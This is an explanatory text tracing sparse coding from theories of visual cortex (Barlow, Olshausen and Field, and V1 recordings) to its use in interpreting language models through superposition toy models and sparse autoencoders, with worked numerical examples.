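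The claims in Hebb's proposal can be tested separately. Completion and persistence distinguish an assembly most sharply from a set of neurons with a common input, because they concern what the group does when that input is partial or absent. Both can be tested without knowing anything about synapses, which makes them useful for artificial networks too, where the members of a group, such as a neuron community in a language model, may have no direct connections to each other.

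## Sparse coding of natural images and the evidence for it in visual cortex

Sparse coding, unlike Hebb's theory of which neurons belong together, concerns how many neurons the brain needs at one time to describe what the eye sees. It grew out of an older question about what the early stages of sensory processing are for.

### From saving impulses to using few neurons

Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, published eleven years before his neuron doctrine, proposed that the relays between the sense organs and the cortex recode messages to reduce their redundancy while losing little information. Redundancy and information are terms from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. If the messages on a nerve pathway carry *H* bits per second and the pathway could carry *C*, the redundancy is 1 − *H*/*C*, the unused share of the capacity. Barlow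 compared the recoding to editing a newspaper, which doesn't report that the sun set the night before because readers already assume it did.

His simplest example was a relay with two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres. At any moment each fibre either carries an impulse or doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both inputs fire together 70 per cent of the time, A alone 15 per cent, B alone 10 per cent and neither 5 per cent. A relay that copies its input sends an average of 1.65 impulses per message. Another relay could send nothing for the most common message, one impulse for A alone or B alone (on different fibres), and two for the rarest message. It would average only 0.35 impulses and lose no information, because every input would still have its own output.

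Proposals of this kind are called efficient coding. They hold that a sensory system conveys as much as possible about its usual inputs with a given amount of resources. Which code is most efficient depends on which resource matters more to save. Suppose a code has to distinguish eight equally likely objects. Three units are enough if each object gets its own pattern of on and off units, with 1.5 units on at a time on average. This code has no redundancy. Using eight units, one per object, reduces activity to one unit at a time but leaves five eighths of the code's capacity unused. Sparse codes are of the eight-unit type, and they are efficient only if limiting activity matters more than limiting the number of units.

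Barlow noticed that the sensory cortex has far more cells than incoming fibres. He speculated that very few active neurons, perhaps only one, might represent a whole scene at any instant. If a million cells shared ten impulses a second, each would fire about once a day. Forty years later, in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) withdrew part of his hypothesis. The two human optic nerves have about two million fibres, while the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process their signals, has about a billion neurons. The extra neurons greatly increase capacity but can't add information, so redundancy must rise.

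He still favoured few active neurons, partly because impulses use a lot of energy and partly because having few active neurons helps an animal learn what predicts food or danger. To learn this, the animal needs to know how often things occur, and a neuron that fires for only one thing can in effect keep count of it. If each thing activates half of all neurons, no single neuron can keep such a count, and estimates combined from many neurons are unreliable.

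The vision researcher David Field pointed out in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties* (1987) that no code is efficient for every kind of picture. If one dot in a hundred is lit, a short list of the lit dots describes the picture. If the picture is a sum of ten wavy gratings, ten numbers out of a possible 65,536 describe it completely, while a list of dots would have to include most of them.

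Field then analysed six photographs of scenery in England and Greece, chosen to contain no buildings or roads. He described them with sets of filters modelled on simple cells, the V1 neurons that respond to an edge or bar at a particular place and angle. He kept the total number of filters fixed and varied how wide a range of spatial frequencies, from coarse to fine detail, each one covered. The filters that packed the most energy into the fewest responses covered between half an octave and one and a half octaves (an octave is a doubling of frequency), which is similar to the range of simple cells. Field said that six pictures could not prove anything, only show that the comparison was possible.

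Field (1994), in *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, contrasted compact codes, which describe an image with fewer cells, with sparse distributed codes, which keep all the cells but use few of them for any one image. Over many images, a sparse distributed code uses every cell equally often. He proposed kurtosis as a signature of such codes. It is high when a cell's responses are mostly near zero and occasionally very large. Across 55 natural scenes, kurtosis peaked when the filters covered the same ranges as cortical cells.

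### Population sparseness and lifetime sparseness

A claim that V1 is sparse can mean that few neurons respond to any one image or that each neuron responds to few images. Researchers call these population sparseness and lifetime sparseness. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* measures both with an index that William Vinje and Jack Gallant used in their recordings from V1. If $r_{ik}$ is the average firing rate of neuron *i* for image *k*, with *m* neurons and *n* images, then

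$$S_{\text{life}}(i) = \frac{1 - \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} r_{ik}\right)^2 \Big/ \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} r_{ik}^2}{1 - 1/n}$$

$$S_{\text{pop}}(k) = \frac{1 - \left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} r_{ik}\right)^2 \Big/ \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} r_{ik}^2}{1 - 1/m}$$

Each index is 0 when all the rates are equal and 1 when only one of them is above zero. Three hypothetical populations of four neurons, each tested with four images, show how much the two indices can differ. "Strongly" means ten impulses a second and "weakly" means one.

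| Responses | Lifetime sparseness | Population sparseness |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron fires strongly for its own image and weakly for the rest | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| All four fire strongly for image 1 and weakly for the rest | 0.79 | 0 |
| Neuron 1 fires strongly for every image, the others weakly | 0 | 0.79 |

Only the top row is a sparse code in Field's sense. The neurons in the middle row are individually selective but redundant. The population in the bottom row looks sparse, but its activity carries no information about which image is on the screen.

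The difference matters because an experimenter with one electrode can measure only lifetime sparseness, while most arguments for sparse coding are about the population. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* reports that for some codes the two are surprisingly poorly correlated. When researchers applied several codes to natural images, filters like those of simple cells had high lifetime kurtosis but rather low population sparseness. Principal components analysis, which describes data by its directions of greatest variation, had the highest population sparseness. This is presumably because a few components account for most of the variation in every picture, much as neuron 1 does in the bottom row. So the kurtosis that Field proposed as the signature of a sparse code doesn't guarantee that few neurons are active at once.

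### The objective and its two steps

Field and Bruno Olshausen turned the proposal into a learning procedure. Its usual modern form is to minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Da\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i |a_i|$$

Here *x* is the list of pixel values in an image patch, the columns of *D* are the atoms of the dictionary, and *a* holds one coefficient for each atom. The reconstruction *Da* is the sum of the atoms weighted by their coefficients. The first term grows with the reconstruction error, and the second grows with the total size of the coefficients. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty on the coefficients.

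The absolute value matters because its slope doesn't flatten near zero. A coefficient has to reduce the error by at least λ for each unit of its size, or its best value is exactly zero. A squared penalty is tiny for small values, so it leaves many small coefficients in place. Atoms also need a fixed length, because otherwise doubling every atom and halving every coefficient would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

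An overcomplete dictionary has more atoms than the input has dimensions, so many combinations of atoms can reconstruct the same image perfectly, and the sparsity penalty determines which one is used. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) examines this case and what it would imply for the cortex.

Training alternates between two steps.

1. **Inferring *a*.** The dictionary stays fixed while the program finds the cheapest coefficients for the current image. One can picture this as a network with one unit per atom. Each unit receives a drive equal to the match between its atom and the image. Every other active unit then subtracts its own activity multiplied by the overlap between the two atoms. The unit settles at whatever remains, less λ, or at zero if the remainder is below λ. (Negative coefficients work the same way with the signs reversed.)
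2. **Updating *D*.** The coefficients stay fixed while every active atom moves a little towards the part of the image that the reconstruction missed, $\Delta D = \eta\,(x - Da)\,a^{\top}$, averaged over many images. With a single atom, this has the same form as Oja's version of the Hebbian rule.

A dictionary of three atoms in two dimensions illustrates the inference step. The atoms are (1,0), (0,1) and the diagonal (1,1)/√2, the input is (1,1), and λ is 0.1.

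| Atoms used | Coefficients | Error term | Penalty | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diagonal alone | 1.314 | 0.005 | 0.131 | 0.136 |
| (1,0) and (0,1) | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.190 |

Only the diagonal atom's unit is active, at 1.314. It subtracts 0.929 from the drive of 1 that each of the other two units receives. The remaining 0.071 is less than λ, so both stay inactive.

If (1,0) stands for a vertical stroke and (0,1) for a horizontal one, the input contains both strokes, but the sparsest code represents them with a single combined atom instead of one atom for each. The unit for the vertical stroke has a coefficient of 0.9 when that stroke appears alone and zero when the horizontal stroke is also present, so a coefficient of zero doesn't mean that the stroke is absent.

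One atom for the pair is a good description if the strokes nearly always occur together, as a plus sign, but merging them hides how the image was made if they occur independently. The objective is the same in both cases. When all atoms have length 1, no code for an input can achieve a lower value of the objective than one that uses a single atom pointing exactly in that input's direction. With unlimited atoms, the dictionary that minimizes the objective would therefore hold one atom for every direction in the training data. A dictionary finds reusable parts only because it has too few atoms to store every combination. Such merging is also a practical problem when researchers apply the method to language models.

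### What the 1996 experiment found

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field first tested their procedure on artificial images whose components they knew. Some images were made of scattered pixels, some of gratings and some of small, overlapping striped patches. Starting from random atoms, the procedure recovered the correct components each time.

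They then used ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 × 512 pixels. They filtered the photographs to even out the strength of coarse and fine detail, since the coarse detail would otherwise dominate the error. They trained 192 atoms on about 400,000 patches of 16 × 16 pixels cut from these photographs. Their penalty was log(1 + *a*²), with a scaling constant, but the absolute value and one other function gave similar results.

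Most of the learned atoms were localised, oriented and bandpass: each covered a small part of the patch, contained stripes at a particular angle, and picked out a limited range of spatial frequencies. These are the three main properties of a simple cell's receptive field, which is the part of the visual scene, and the pattern within it, that drives the cell. To compare their units fairly with real neurons, Olshausen and Field also probed them as an experimenter would, with small spots at every position, and got receptive fields much like the atoms.

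The atoms matched simple cells well but not exactly. They covered 1.1 octaves on average, against about 1.5 for simple cells, and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, against about 2. The coefficients became sparser during training, with kurtosis rising from 7 to 20, while the error stayed at a tenth of the image variance. The starting value of 7 came from random atoms, so the penalty made responses heavy-tailed before the network had learned anything about photographs.

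By contrast, principal components analysis of 8 × 8 patches of natural scenes produced components that spread across the whole patch and mostly resembled no known receptive field. The method uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, but an edge depends on many pixels lining up. Scrambling the phases of a photograph's spatial frequencies destroys its edges but preserves the pairwise correlations, so the principal components stay the same.

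### From matching filters to a sparse-coding cortex

Many processes other than minimising this objective produce the same filters, so the shape of the receptive fields in visual cortex is not enough to infer that the cortex learns them by minimising a similar objective. In Hesse's terms, the shape of the filters is the shared property and the process that made them is the property to infer.

Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski found in 1997 that independent component analysis, which looks for filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible, also learns localised, oriented edge filters from natural scenes. In 2011, Andrew Saxe and colleagues trained several learning algorithms on natural inputs and found that a number of them reproduced features of receptive fields in the cortical areas for vision, hearing and touch. The same algorithms also accounted for how receptive fields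 change when animals grow up in an altered environment, so even this more demanding test didn't single out one algorithm. Olshausen and Field had already listed other algorithms in 1996 that were based on similar principles and might well give the same result.

A defender of sparse coding can answer that many of these rival methods are related to it. With as many atoms as input dimensions and no noise, sparse coding becomes a version of independent component analysis. Clustering algorithms assign each input to a single group, which makes their codes as sparse as possible. On this view, the similar results from these methods support the general principle, even if they can't identify the exact objective.

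The reply doesn't cover every case it needs to. The image classifier that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built in 2012 learned to name the objects in photographs, and its first layer developed oriented edge filters even though nothing in its training rewarded a sparse description. All these systems were trained on natural photographs. Olshausen and Field wrote that their result should not surprise anyone, because natural images contain localised, oriented structure. The filters therefore show that V1 suits the statistics of natural scenes, but they are much weaker evidence about why it does.

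Finer details of the filters might discriminate better. Simple cells have more varied receptive fields than the 1996 network learned. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* describes a later network that learns a realistic range of them. It also addresses a doubt about biological plausibility. In the 1996 network, each atom changes during learning according to an error that depends on all the other active atoms, and a real synapse has no obvious access to that information. In the later network, units emit spikes and each connection changes using only signals available at that connection. This removes an objection to the hypothesis, but evidence in its favour still has to come from measurements of the cortex.

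### Recordings from visual cortex

The best-known evidence in favour comes from Vinje and Gallant, who in 2000 recorded from V1 neurons in awake macaques. They showed the monkeys image sequences that imitated what reaches the eye during free viewing of a natural scene. The images either covered only the neuron's classical receptive field, the region where a stimulus alone can make the neuron fire, or extended well beyond it. The larger images made individual neurons more selective and the responses of different neurons less alike.

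The inference step predicts this result. More of the scene activates more neurons, which suppress responses that other neurons have made redundant, as the diagonal unit silences the other two in the three-atom example. But the study measured lifetime sparseness, one neuron at a time, and found an increase rather than an absolute level. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* notes that there is no obvious absolute standard for calling cortical activity sparse, and that other recordings show dense activity or a mixture.

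Natural behaviour seems to make V1 responses even sparser. In *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1*, V1 cells responded more strongly, and to fewer image patches, during active viewing than when an image was flashed. Experiments with flashed images may therefore understate how selective these cells usually are.

Imaging with fluorescent proteins made it possible to measure population sparseness directly. In *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) imaged large numbers of neurons at once in awake macaques. On average, only about 0.5 per cent of the neurons responded to a given natural image at more than half of their own peak response.

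The figure depends a good deal on the criterion. Suppose a neuron's firing rates across 2,000 images follow an exponential distribution, in which low rates are common and high rates progressively rarer. Its index of lifetime sparseness would be a moderate 0.5, but its highest rate would be about eight times its average, so it would exceed half its peak for fewer than 2 per cent of the images. Tang and colleagues found sparser responses than this, but a criterion based on the peak makes almost any skewed response look rare. Their method also records only from the upper layers of the cortex and can miss isolated spikes.

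*Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates* raises a different problem. In a truly sparse code, different images should activate different sets of neurons. The paper analyzed recordings from several areas of monkey cortex, including V1, and found that population responses to different stimuli were strongly correlated. Some neurons were more active than others whatever the animal saw, as in the bottom row of the table of invented populations. An index of population sparseness can't distinguish such a population from one in which different neurons respond to different images.

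*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) questions how typical the selective, mostly silent neuron is. The researchers recorded from 453 neurons in macaque V1 and 394 in V4, an area further along the visual pathway. For each neuron, they trained an artificial network to predict its responses. They kept the neurons whose responses were predicted well, 443 in V1 and 205 in V4, and used the networks to estimate how each would respond to 1.2 million images.

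The neurons ranged continuously from very selective to barely selective, without splitting into two types. Many of the less selective ones fired steadily when the screen was grey. Some images raised their firing above this baseline and others lowered it, and the images that lowered it had recognisable features in common. The same pattern appeared in three visual areas of the mouse.

In a code that used as few impulses as possible, a neuron that wasn't contributing to the description of an image should be silent, and these neurons aren't. But Karantzas and colleagues measured sparseness by skewness, which can miss the kind of sparseness in the 1996 model. Skewness is high when a neuron has a few very strong responses on one side of its usual rate. The model penalizes positive and negative coefficients equally, so a neuron that stayed near its baseline for most images, and occasionally went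 far above or below it, could be using the model's code and have a skewness near zero. Maintaining the baseline would take impulses, which undermines the argument that sparse coding saves energy, but the description of the image could still be sparse.

Their conclusions rest largely on predicted responses. In the monkeys, the skewness of the predicted responses correlated only moderately with that of the recorded responses (0.54 in V1 and 0.66 in V4), although the agreement was better in the mice. Even if the networks predict responses to familiar types of image well, they may not predict responses to the extreme images on which the analysis relies.

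Karantzas and colleagues cite earlier recordings in which the spike counts of visual neurons were roughly exponential. If a neuron's average firing rate is fixed, an exponential distribution makes its responses most varied, and so lets it convey the most information when noise is low. Efficient coding with a limit on average firing can therefore predict moderate lifetime sparseness. A neuron that is silent for nearly every image would convey less information than its average firing rate allows, so evidence for this kind of efficient coding can count against extreme sparseness.

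Sparse coding also predicts that neurons with similar preferences should compete most, because in the inference step units suppress each other in proportion to the overlap of their atoms. Selmaan Chettih and Christopher Harvey tested for such competition in 2019 by using light to activate single neurons in mouse V1. The activated neuron tended to suppress its neighbours, and the suppression was stronger on average when the two had similar preferences. This is better evidence than a resemblance between filters, because it bears on the mechanism. A neuron can excite a neighbour directly and at the same time suppress it more strongly through inhibitory cells, so the result is compatible with the finding of Ding and colleagues that similar neurons form more excitatory synapses with each other.

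### Whether sparseness is the goal of visual cortex

In a 2005 article, Olshausen and Field questioned how well neuroscientists understood V1. They multiplied a rough estimate of the share of its neurons that experiments had sampled by the share of those neurons' activity that models could predict, and got about 15 per cent. A theory that accounts for the receptive fields of simple cells may therefore explain only a small part of what V1 does. They also argued that electrodes tend to pick up neurons that fire often, which would make the cortex look less sparse than it is. In 2001, Barlow had thought it just possible that there was a large reserve of almost silent neurons, but saw no convincing evidence for it. Imaging has since reduced this bias but not removed it, because imaging misses some spikes.

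Since then, modellers have extended the theory to more of what V1 neurons do. A neuron's response to a pattern levels off as contrast rises and weakens when a second pattern covers the first. Physiologists describe both effects with divisive normalisation, a formula that divides a neuron's response by the activity of surrounding neurons. *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization* (2025) combines this formula with sparse coding. Its model learns from 16 × 16 patches of ten natural images, much as in 1996, but its responses can't go below zero. Farzmahdi, Kohn and Coen-Cagli (2025), in *Relating natural image statistics to patterns of response covariability*, start from the related premise that V1 infers the hidden features that make up an image, and use it to explain the variability that pairs of macaque neurons share. Such work supports the idea that V1 performs some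 sort of inference about images, but it is much less informative about whether that inference keeps the number of active neurons low.

In 2019, Carsen Stringer and colleagues published a result that some read as a challenge to efficient coding. They recorded about 10,000 neurons at once in mouse V1 while the animals saw 2,800 natural images, and ranked the dimensions of the combined activity by how much variation each one accounted for. The *n*th dimension accounted for an amount nearly proportional to 1/*n*, with no cutoff beyond which the remaining dimensions were negligible. The mouse's code was between one with no redundancy, which would spread the variation evenly over all the dimensions, and a very redundant one, which would concentrate it in a few. This might be useful, because the researchers showed mathematically that if the amounts fell off any more slowly, a tiny change in the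 image could produce a large change in the activity.

The result is evidence against complete removal of redundancy, an idea Barlow had already given up, but not against sparseness. This is because dimensionality describes how activity varies across many images, while population sparseness describes the activity for a single image. In the top row of the table of invented populations, one of the four neurons fires strongly each time, yet the four patterns point in four independent directions.

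Anton Spanne and Henrik Jörntell criticised sparse coding more directly in *Questioning the Role of Sparse Coding in the Brain* (2015). They consider the experimental support doubtful and argue that sparseness has drawbacks as well as benefits, above all for generalisation. To illustrate this with the three-atom example, suppose an animal learns that the vertical stroke means food by strengthening the output of the unit for that stroke. When the vertical and horizontal strokes appear together, that unit is silent, so the animal can't apply what it has learned. A less sparse code would use the units for both strokes, and the animal would at least partly recognise the sign for food.

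Barlow's argument about counting is the best answer to this. A code that activates many of the same neurons for two situations makes it hard to learn the difference between them when they call for different actions, though he agreed that overlap does no harm and helps learning to transfer when they call for the same action. The right degree of sparseness then depends on what the animal has to do with the information. The 1996 objective leaves this out, since it rewards only faithful reconstruction and low activity. Spanne and Jörntell add that inhibitory neurons and silent synapses, which currently transmit no signal, could provide the fast learning and large memory usually credited to sparse codes. If so, those benefits don't show that the cortex needs to be especially sparse.

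## How sparse coding became a method for reading artificial networks

Olshausen and Field proposed sparse coding as a theory of what V1 neurons do, but their objective can be applied to any list of numbers. An analyst can use it to decompose data from a system without assuming that the system uses sparse coding. From about 2012, researchers applied it to the vectors that language programs use to represent words.

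### From word vectors to transformers

A word embedding program uses a large amount of text to give each word a vector of a few hundred numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. People can rarely interpret the individual numbers. In 2012, Brian Murphy and colleagues made them easier to interpret by computing sparse vectors without negative values. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reviews this and later work, and describes a test in which people look for the odd word out in a list such as "one, two, three, elephant", where the other words all score highly on the same dimension. People's precision rose from 46 per cent with ordinary vectors to 92 per cent with Murphy's.

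A word with several meanings gets only one vector. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that this vector is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have had, with more common senses weighted more heavily. To test this, they chose pairs of unrelated words, replaced both words in each pair with one invented word throughout a text, and retrained the program. The cosine between the learned vector and the predicted sum, where 1 means the same direction, was about 0.9 with ten pairs and still above 0.7 with 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90 per cent of the vocabulary.

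Infinitely many sums give the same vector, so knowing that a vector is a sum doesn't reveal its parts. Arora and colleagues narrowed the choice by making all words share one dictionary of about 2,000 atoms, with at most five atoms per word. Citing Olshausen and Field, they ran sparse coding on 300-dimensional word vectors trained on Wikipedia. For "tie", one atom was close to "trousers" and "blouse", another to "scoreline" and "equaliser", and a third to "wires" and "cables". The fifth, close to "operatic" and "soprano", was wrong, and they report that the last atom or two often were. The method did about as well as graduate students who weren't native English speakers at picking out a word's true senses from 20 candidates.

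A transformer's vectors, by contrast, change from layer to layer and depend on the surrounding text. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), by Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Yann LeCun and Olshausen, extended the method to such vectors in Google's language model BERT. It used one dictionary for all layers, so a reader could follow an atom through the model. According to Klindt and colleagues, word meanings became more distinct in later layers, and some atoms responded to repeated patterns in the text.

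### Superposition in two dimensions

These dictionaries were overcomplete, and it wasn't obvious why a network would represent more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks learn to do this when features are rarely active.

The simplest case has three features in two dimensions. Each feature has a direction of length 1, and the directions are 120° apart. The activation vector is the sum of the directions of all active features. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the activation vector and that feature's direction, and replaces any negative result with zero. The dot product of two different features' directions is −½, which gives the following readings.

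| Active features | Readings before clipping | Readings after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| all three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network reads a single active feature perfectly, but it reads two active features at half strength each, and three cancel out. These errors matter more when features coincide often. If each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, exactly two are active for 0.71 per cent of inputs and all three for about 0.01 per cent, so the network makes an error on about 0.7 per cent of inputs.

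The alternative is to give two features perpendicular directions and drop the third, always guessing 0.05 for it. The average squared error per input is then 0.0475, compared with about 0.004 for the three directions at 120°. The 120° arrangement has the lower error as long as each feature is active less than a third of the time. This advantage depends on clipping. Without it, a single active feature would produce readings of −½ for the other two, the average error would be 0.079, and dropping a feature would be better.

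Elhage and colleagues let training find the arrangement. Their network compressed an input *x* with a matrix *W* and tried to rebuild it as

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

where ReLU is the clipping function. Each element of *x* stood for one feature. It was zero with a chosen probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, and some features counted for more than others in the error. With five features, two dimensions and every feature always active, the network kept the two most important features and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five as a pentagon. A version without the clipping never stored more features than it had dimensions. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which uses the same small network as a test case, also reports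 that the feature directions can form regular polygons.

Large models have many more than two dimensions. Only *n* directions can be exactly perpendicular in *n* dimensions, but the number that can be almost perpendicular grows exponentially with *n*. When features lie along almost perpendicular directions, each active feature disturbs the readings of the others only slightly.

Networks can also compute with features in superposition. Computing an absolute value exactly takes two units that clip negative values, so 40 units can do this for 20 features. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 such units to do it for 100 features. When features were rare enough, the network computed useful approximations for more features than it had units.

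These results came from networks whose inputs the researchers had designed to consist of sparse, independent features. They cited Olshausen and Field's work on images to support the assumption that natural features are sparse. They considered it very unclear how much would carry over to real networks, and thought the neat polygons might be partly a quirk of the small model. The experiments show under what conditions gradient descent can produce superposition, but they don't show that language models contain it.

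### Polysemantic units and mixed selectivity

Researchers call a unit polysemantic when they observe it responding to several seemingly unrelated things. Superposition, which people often confuse with polysemanticity, is one hypothesis about the cause. Under this hypothesis, a layer represents more features than it has units, so some units must take part in representing several features.

Polysemantic units can also occur without superposition. In the four-unit network with mixed weights described earlier, every unit responds to both colour and shape. But the network has more units than features, and adding and subtracting the units' outputs recovers both features exactly. A unit can also look polysemantic because the researcher hasn't recognised what it responds to. For example, a unit that responds to bats, dolphins and submarines might represent sonar, which all three use.

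Superposition can also occur without polysemantic units. The individual dimensions of the residual stream have no special status, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it would produce a model that behaves identically. It therefore makes little sense to ask what a single dimension responds to, but the stream can still hold more features than it has dimensions.

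Neuroscientists have a similar-sounding term, mixed selectivity, for neurons whose responses depend on several aspects of a task. The best-known study, by Mattia Rigotti and colleagues in 2013, analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two objects and the order in which they appeared. Many neurons responded to combinations of objects and task type in ways that weren't the sum of separate responses. These combined responses gave the population's activity more dimensions than the separate aspects of the task would have needed. The number of dimensions fell when the monkeys made mistakes.

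The playing pieces from the first section show why extra dimensions are useful. Suppose a network has to respond to red squares and blue circles but not to red circles or blue squares. If its units encode only colour *c* and shape *s*, no weighted sum of their outputs can separate the two groups at any cut-off. Adding a unit with output *cs*, which is on only for red circles, makes them separable, because *c* + *s* − 2*cs* is 1 for the first group and 0 for the second.

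Mixed selectivity of this kind spreads a few variables over more dimensions than they strictly require, whereas superposition represents more features than there are dimensions. Both can make an individual neuron or unit hard to interpret, but Rigotti's result is not evidence for superposition. Separating the neurons' responses into pure features also would not necessarily help to explain them, because the combinations make the extra decisions possible.

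### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer holds sparse features in superposition, dictionary learning might recover them. In 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, and separately Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try this on language models. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an intermediate layer. A sparse autoencoder keeps most units in that layer at zero, and machine-learning courses had taught the technique for over a decade. Bricken and colleagues studied a very small transformer whose only MLP layer had 512 units, and described that layer's activity with a dictionary of 4,096 atoms.

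For an activation vector *x*, an SAE calculates

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = Da + b_d$$

The first equation is the encoder, which produces one coefficient per atom. The second is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation vector from the atoms in *D*. Training reduces

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i a_i$$

which is the sparse-coding objective again, apart from a factor of ½. The coefficients need no absolute-value signs because clipping has already removed the negative ones. One training step goes as follows.

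1. Run the language model on some text and record one layer's activation vectors for a batch of tokens.
2. Calculate the coefficients *a* and the reconstruction for each vector.
3. Adjust $W_e$, $b_e$, *D* and $b_d$ by one step of gradient descent on the objective.
4. Rescale every atom to length 1, for the same reason as in sparse coding.

The language model's own weights stay fixed throughout, and the objective contains nothing about its predictions.

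*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) describes a small modern example, an SAE trained on activation vectors from the ninth layer of GPT-2 Small for 406 million tokens. The vectors had 768 dimensions and the dictionary had 16,896 atoms, or 22 per dimension. On average, about 36 atoms were active for each token. Eleven per cent of the atoms were "dead", meaning that they were never active, even though O'Neill and colleagues reset dead atoms to new random directions every 15,000 steps. Dead atoms are a common problem because an atom that is never active receives no correction from the reconstruction error.

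In 2024 researchers applied the method to commercial models. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million atoms on activations from GPT-4. Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet and found the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature mentioned earlier, along with features that seemed to concern deception, bias and dangerous content. Google DeepMind released SAEs for every layer of its Gemma 2 models, which researchers without large computing resources could use.

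### Line by line against the 1996 model

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEs as built directly on decades of work in sparse coding. The mathematics supports this, but the two methods differ in several ways. The table uses O'Neill and colleagues' GPT-2 example.

| | Olshausen and Field, 1996 | SAE on GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | photographs, in patches of 256 pixels | activation vectors of 768 numbers |
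| Dictionary | 192 atoms | 16,896 atoms |
| Coefficients | positive or negative | positive or zero |
| Finding the coefficients | repeated adjustment for each patch | one pass through a trained encoder |
| Updating the dictionary | reconstruction error times coefficients | the same, while the encoder also changes |
| What an atom is compared with | the receptive field of a neuron | a feature of another network |

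An atom learned from activation vectors should be interpreted differently from one learned from photographs. Patterns in photographs come from the scenery and the camera, while those in activation vectors come partly from the text and partly from what the language model does with it. The sparse coding objective doesn't separate the text's contribution from the model's.

The single encoder pass makes SAEs practical for hundreds of millions of vectors, but it is less accurate. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because the program trains an encoder once instead of solving a new problem for every input. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's code and the best available sparse code.

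The gap arises because a single pass doesn't correct for overlap between features. With the three features at 120°, it gives features 1 and 2 readings of ½ each when both are active. Sparse coding would treat these readings as a first guess and adjust them repeatedly. Because the two atoms have an overlap of −½, each active unit raises the other by half its own activity, so the readings go from ½ to ¾, then ⅞, and approach the correct value of 1 (or slightly less, because of the sparsity penalty). The third unit stays at zero.

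No choice of weights can close the gap in this example. If the encoder's unit for feature 1 must output 1 whenever that feature is active, with or without one of the other two, then adding feature 2's or feature 3's direction to the input can't change the unit's weighted sum. Feature 1's direction is exactly the opposite of the other two added together, so adding it can't change the weighted sum either. The unit would therefore give the same output for every input, including those without feature 1.

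O'Neill and colleagues proved more generally that an encoder of this kind must have an amortisation gap if two or more features can be active at once and the layer has fewer dimensions than there are features. This holds even when the layer has enough dimensions for an ideal method to recover the features. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) also defines an SAE as an amortised approximation to sparse coding, with a gap of zero only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough.

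The theorem covers every possible combination of active features, but it doesn't measure the gap on real data. In the example, the gap affects only the 0.7 per cent of inputs with coinciding features. In GPT-2, where dozens of atoms are active for a typical token, nearly every input has coinciding features, but each pair interferes less because there are more dimensions. O'Neill and colleagues tested artificial data with 16 features, three active at a time, in 8 dimensions, and found that sparse coding's coefficients matched the true ones more than 10 per cent better than an SAE's did.

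Bricken and colleagues worried that an encoder more powerful than the SAE's simple one might extract information that the transformer never uses. A unit in the next layer has to read a feature much as an SAE does, with one weighted sum and one clipping step. If the network can't read two coinciding features at full strength, a method that can is describing information that isn't available to the network in that step. O'Neill and colleagues consider the restriction to a simple encoder too strict, since a layer's activations are the product of many earlier rounds of computation. When they used an encoder with an extra hidden layer on GPT-2, its features scored as easier to explain than the SAE's on an automated test. Full sparse coding did no better than the SAE on that test, although they suspect that they hadn't trained it well enough.

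Other researchers have put the repeated steps back into the encoder. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) adapts matching pursuit, an older sparse coding algorithm. It selects the atom that best matches the input, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats this on what remains. On artificial data with broad categories and subcategories, this method recovered the hierarchy better than standard SAEs did.

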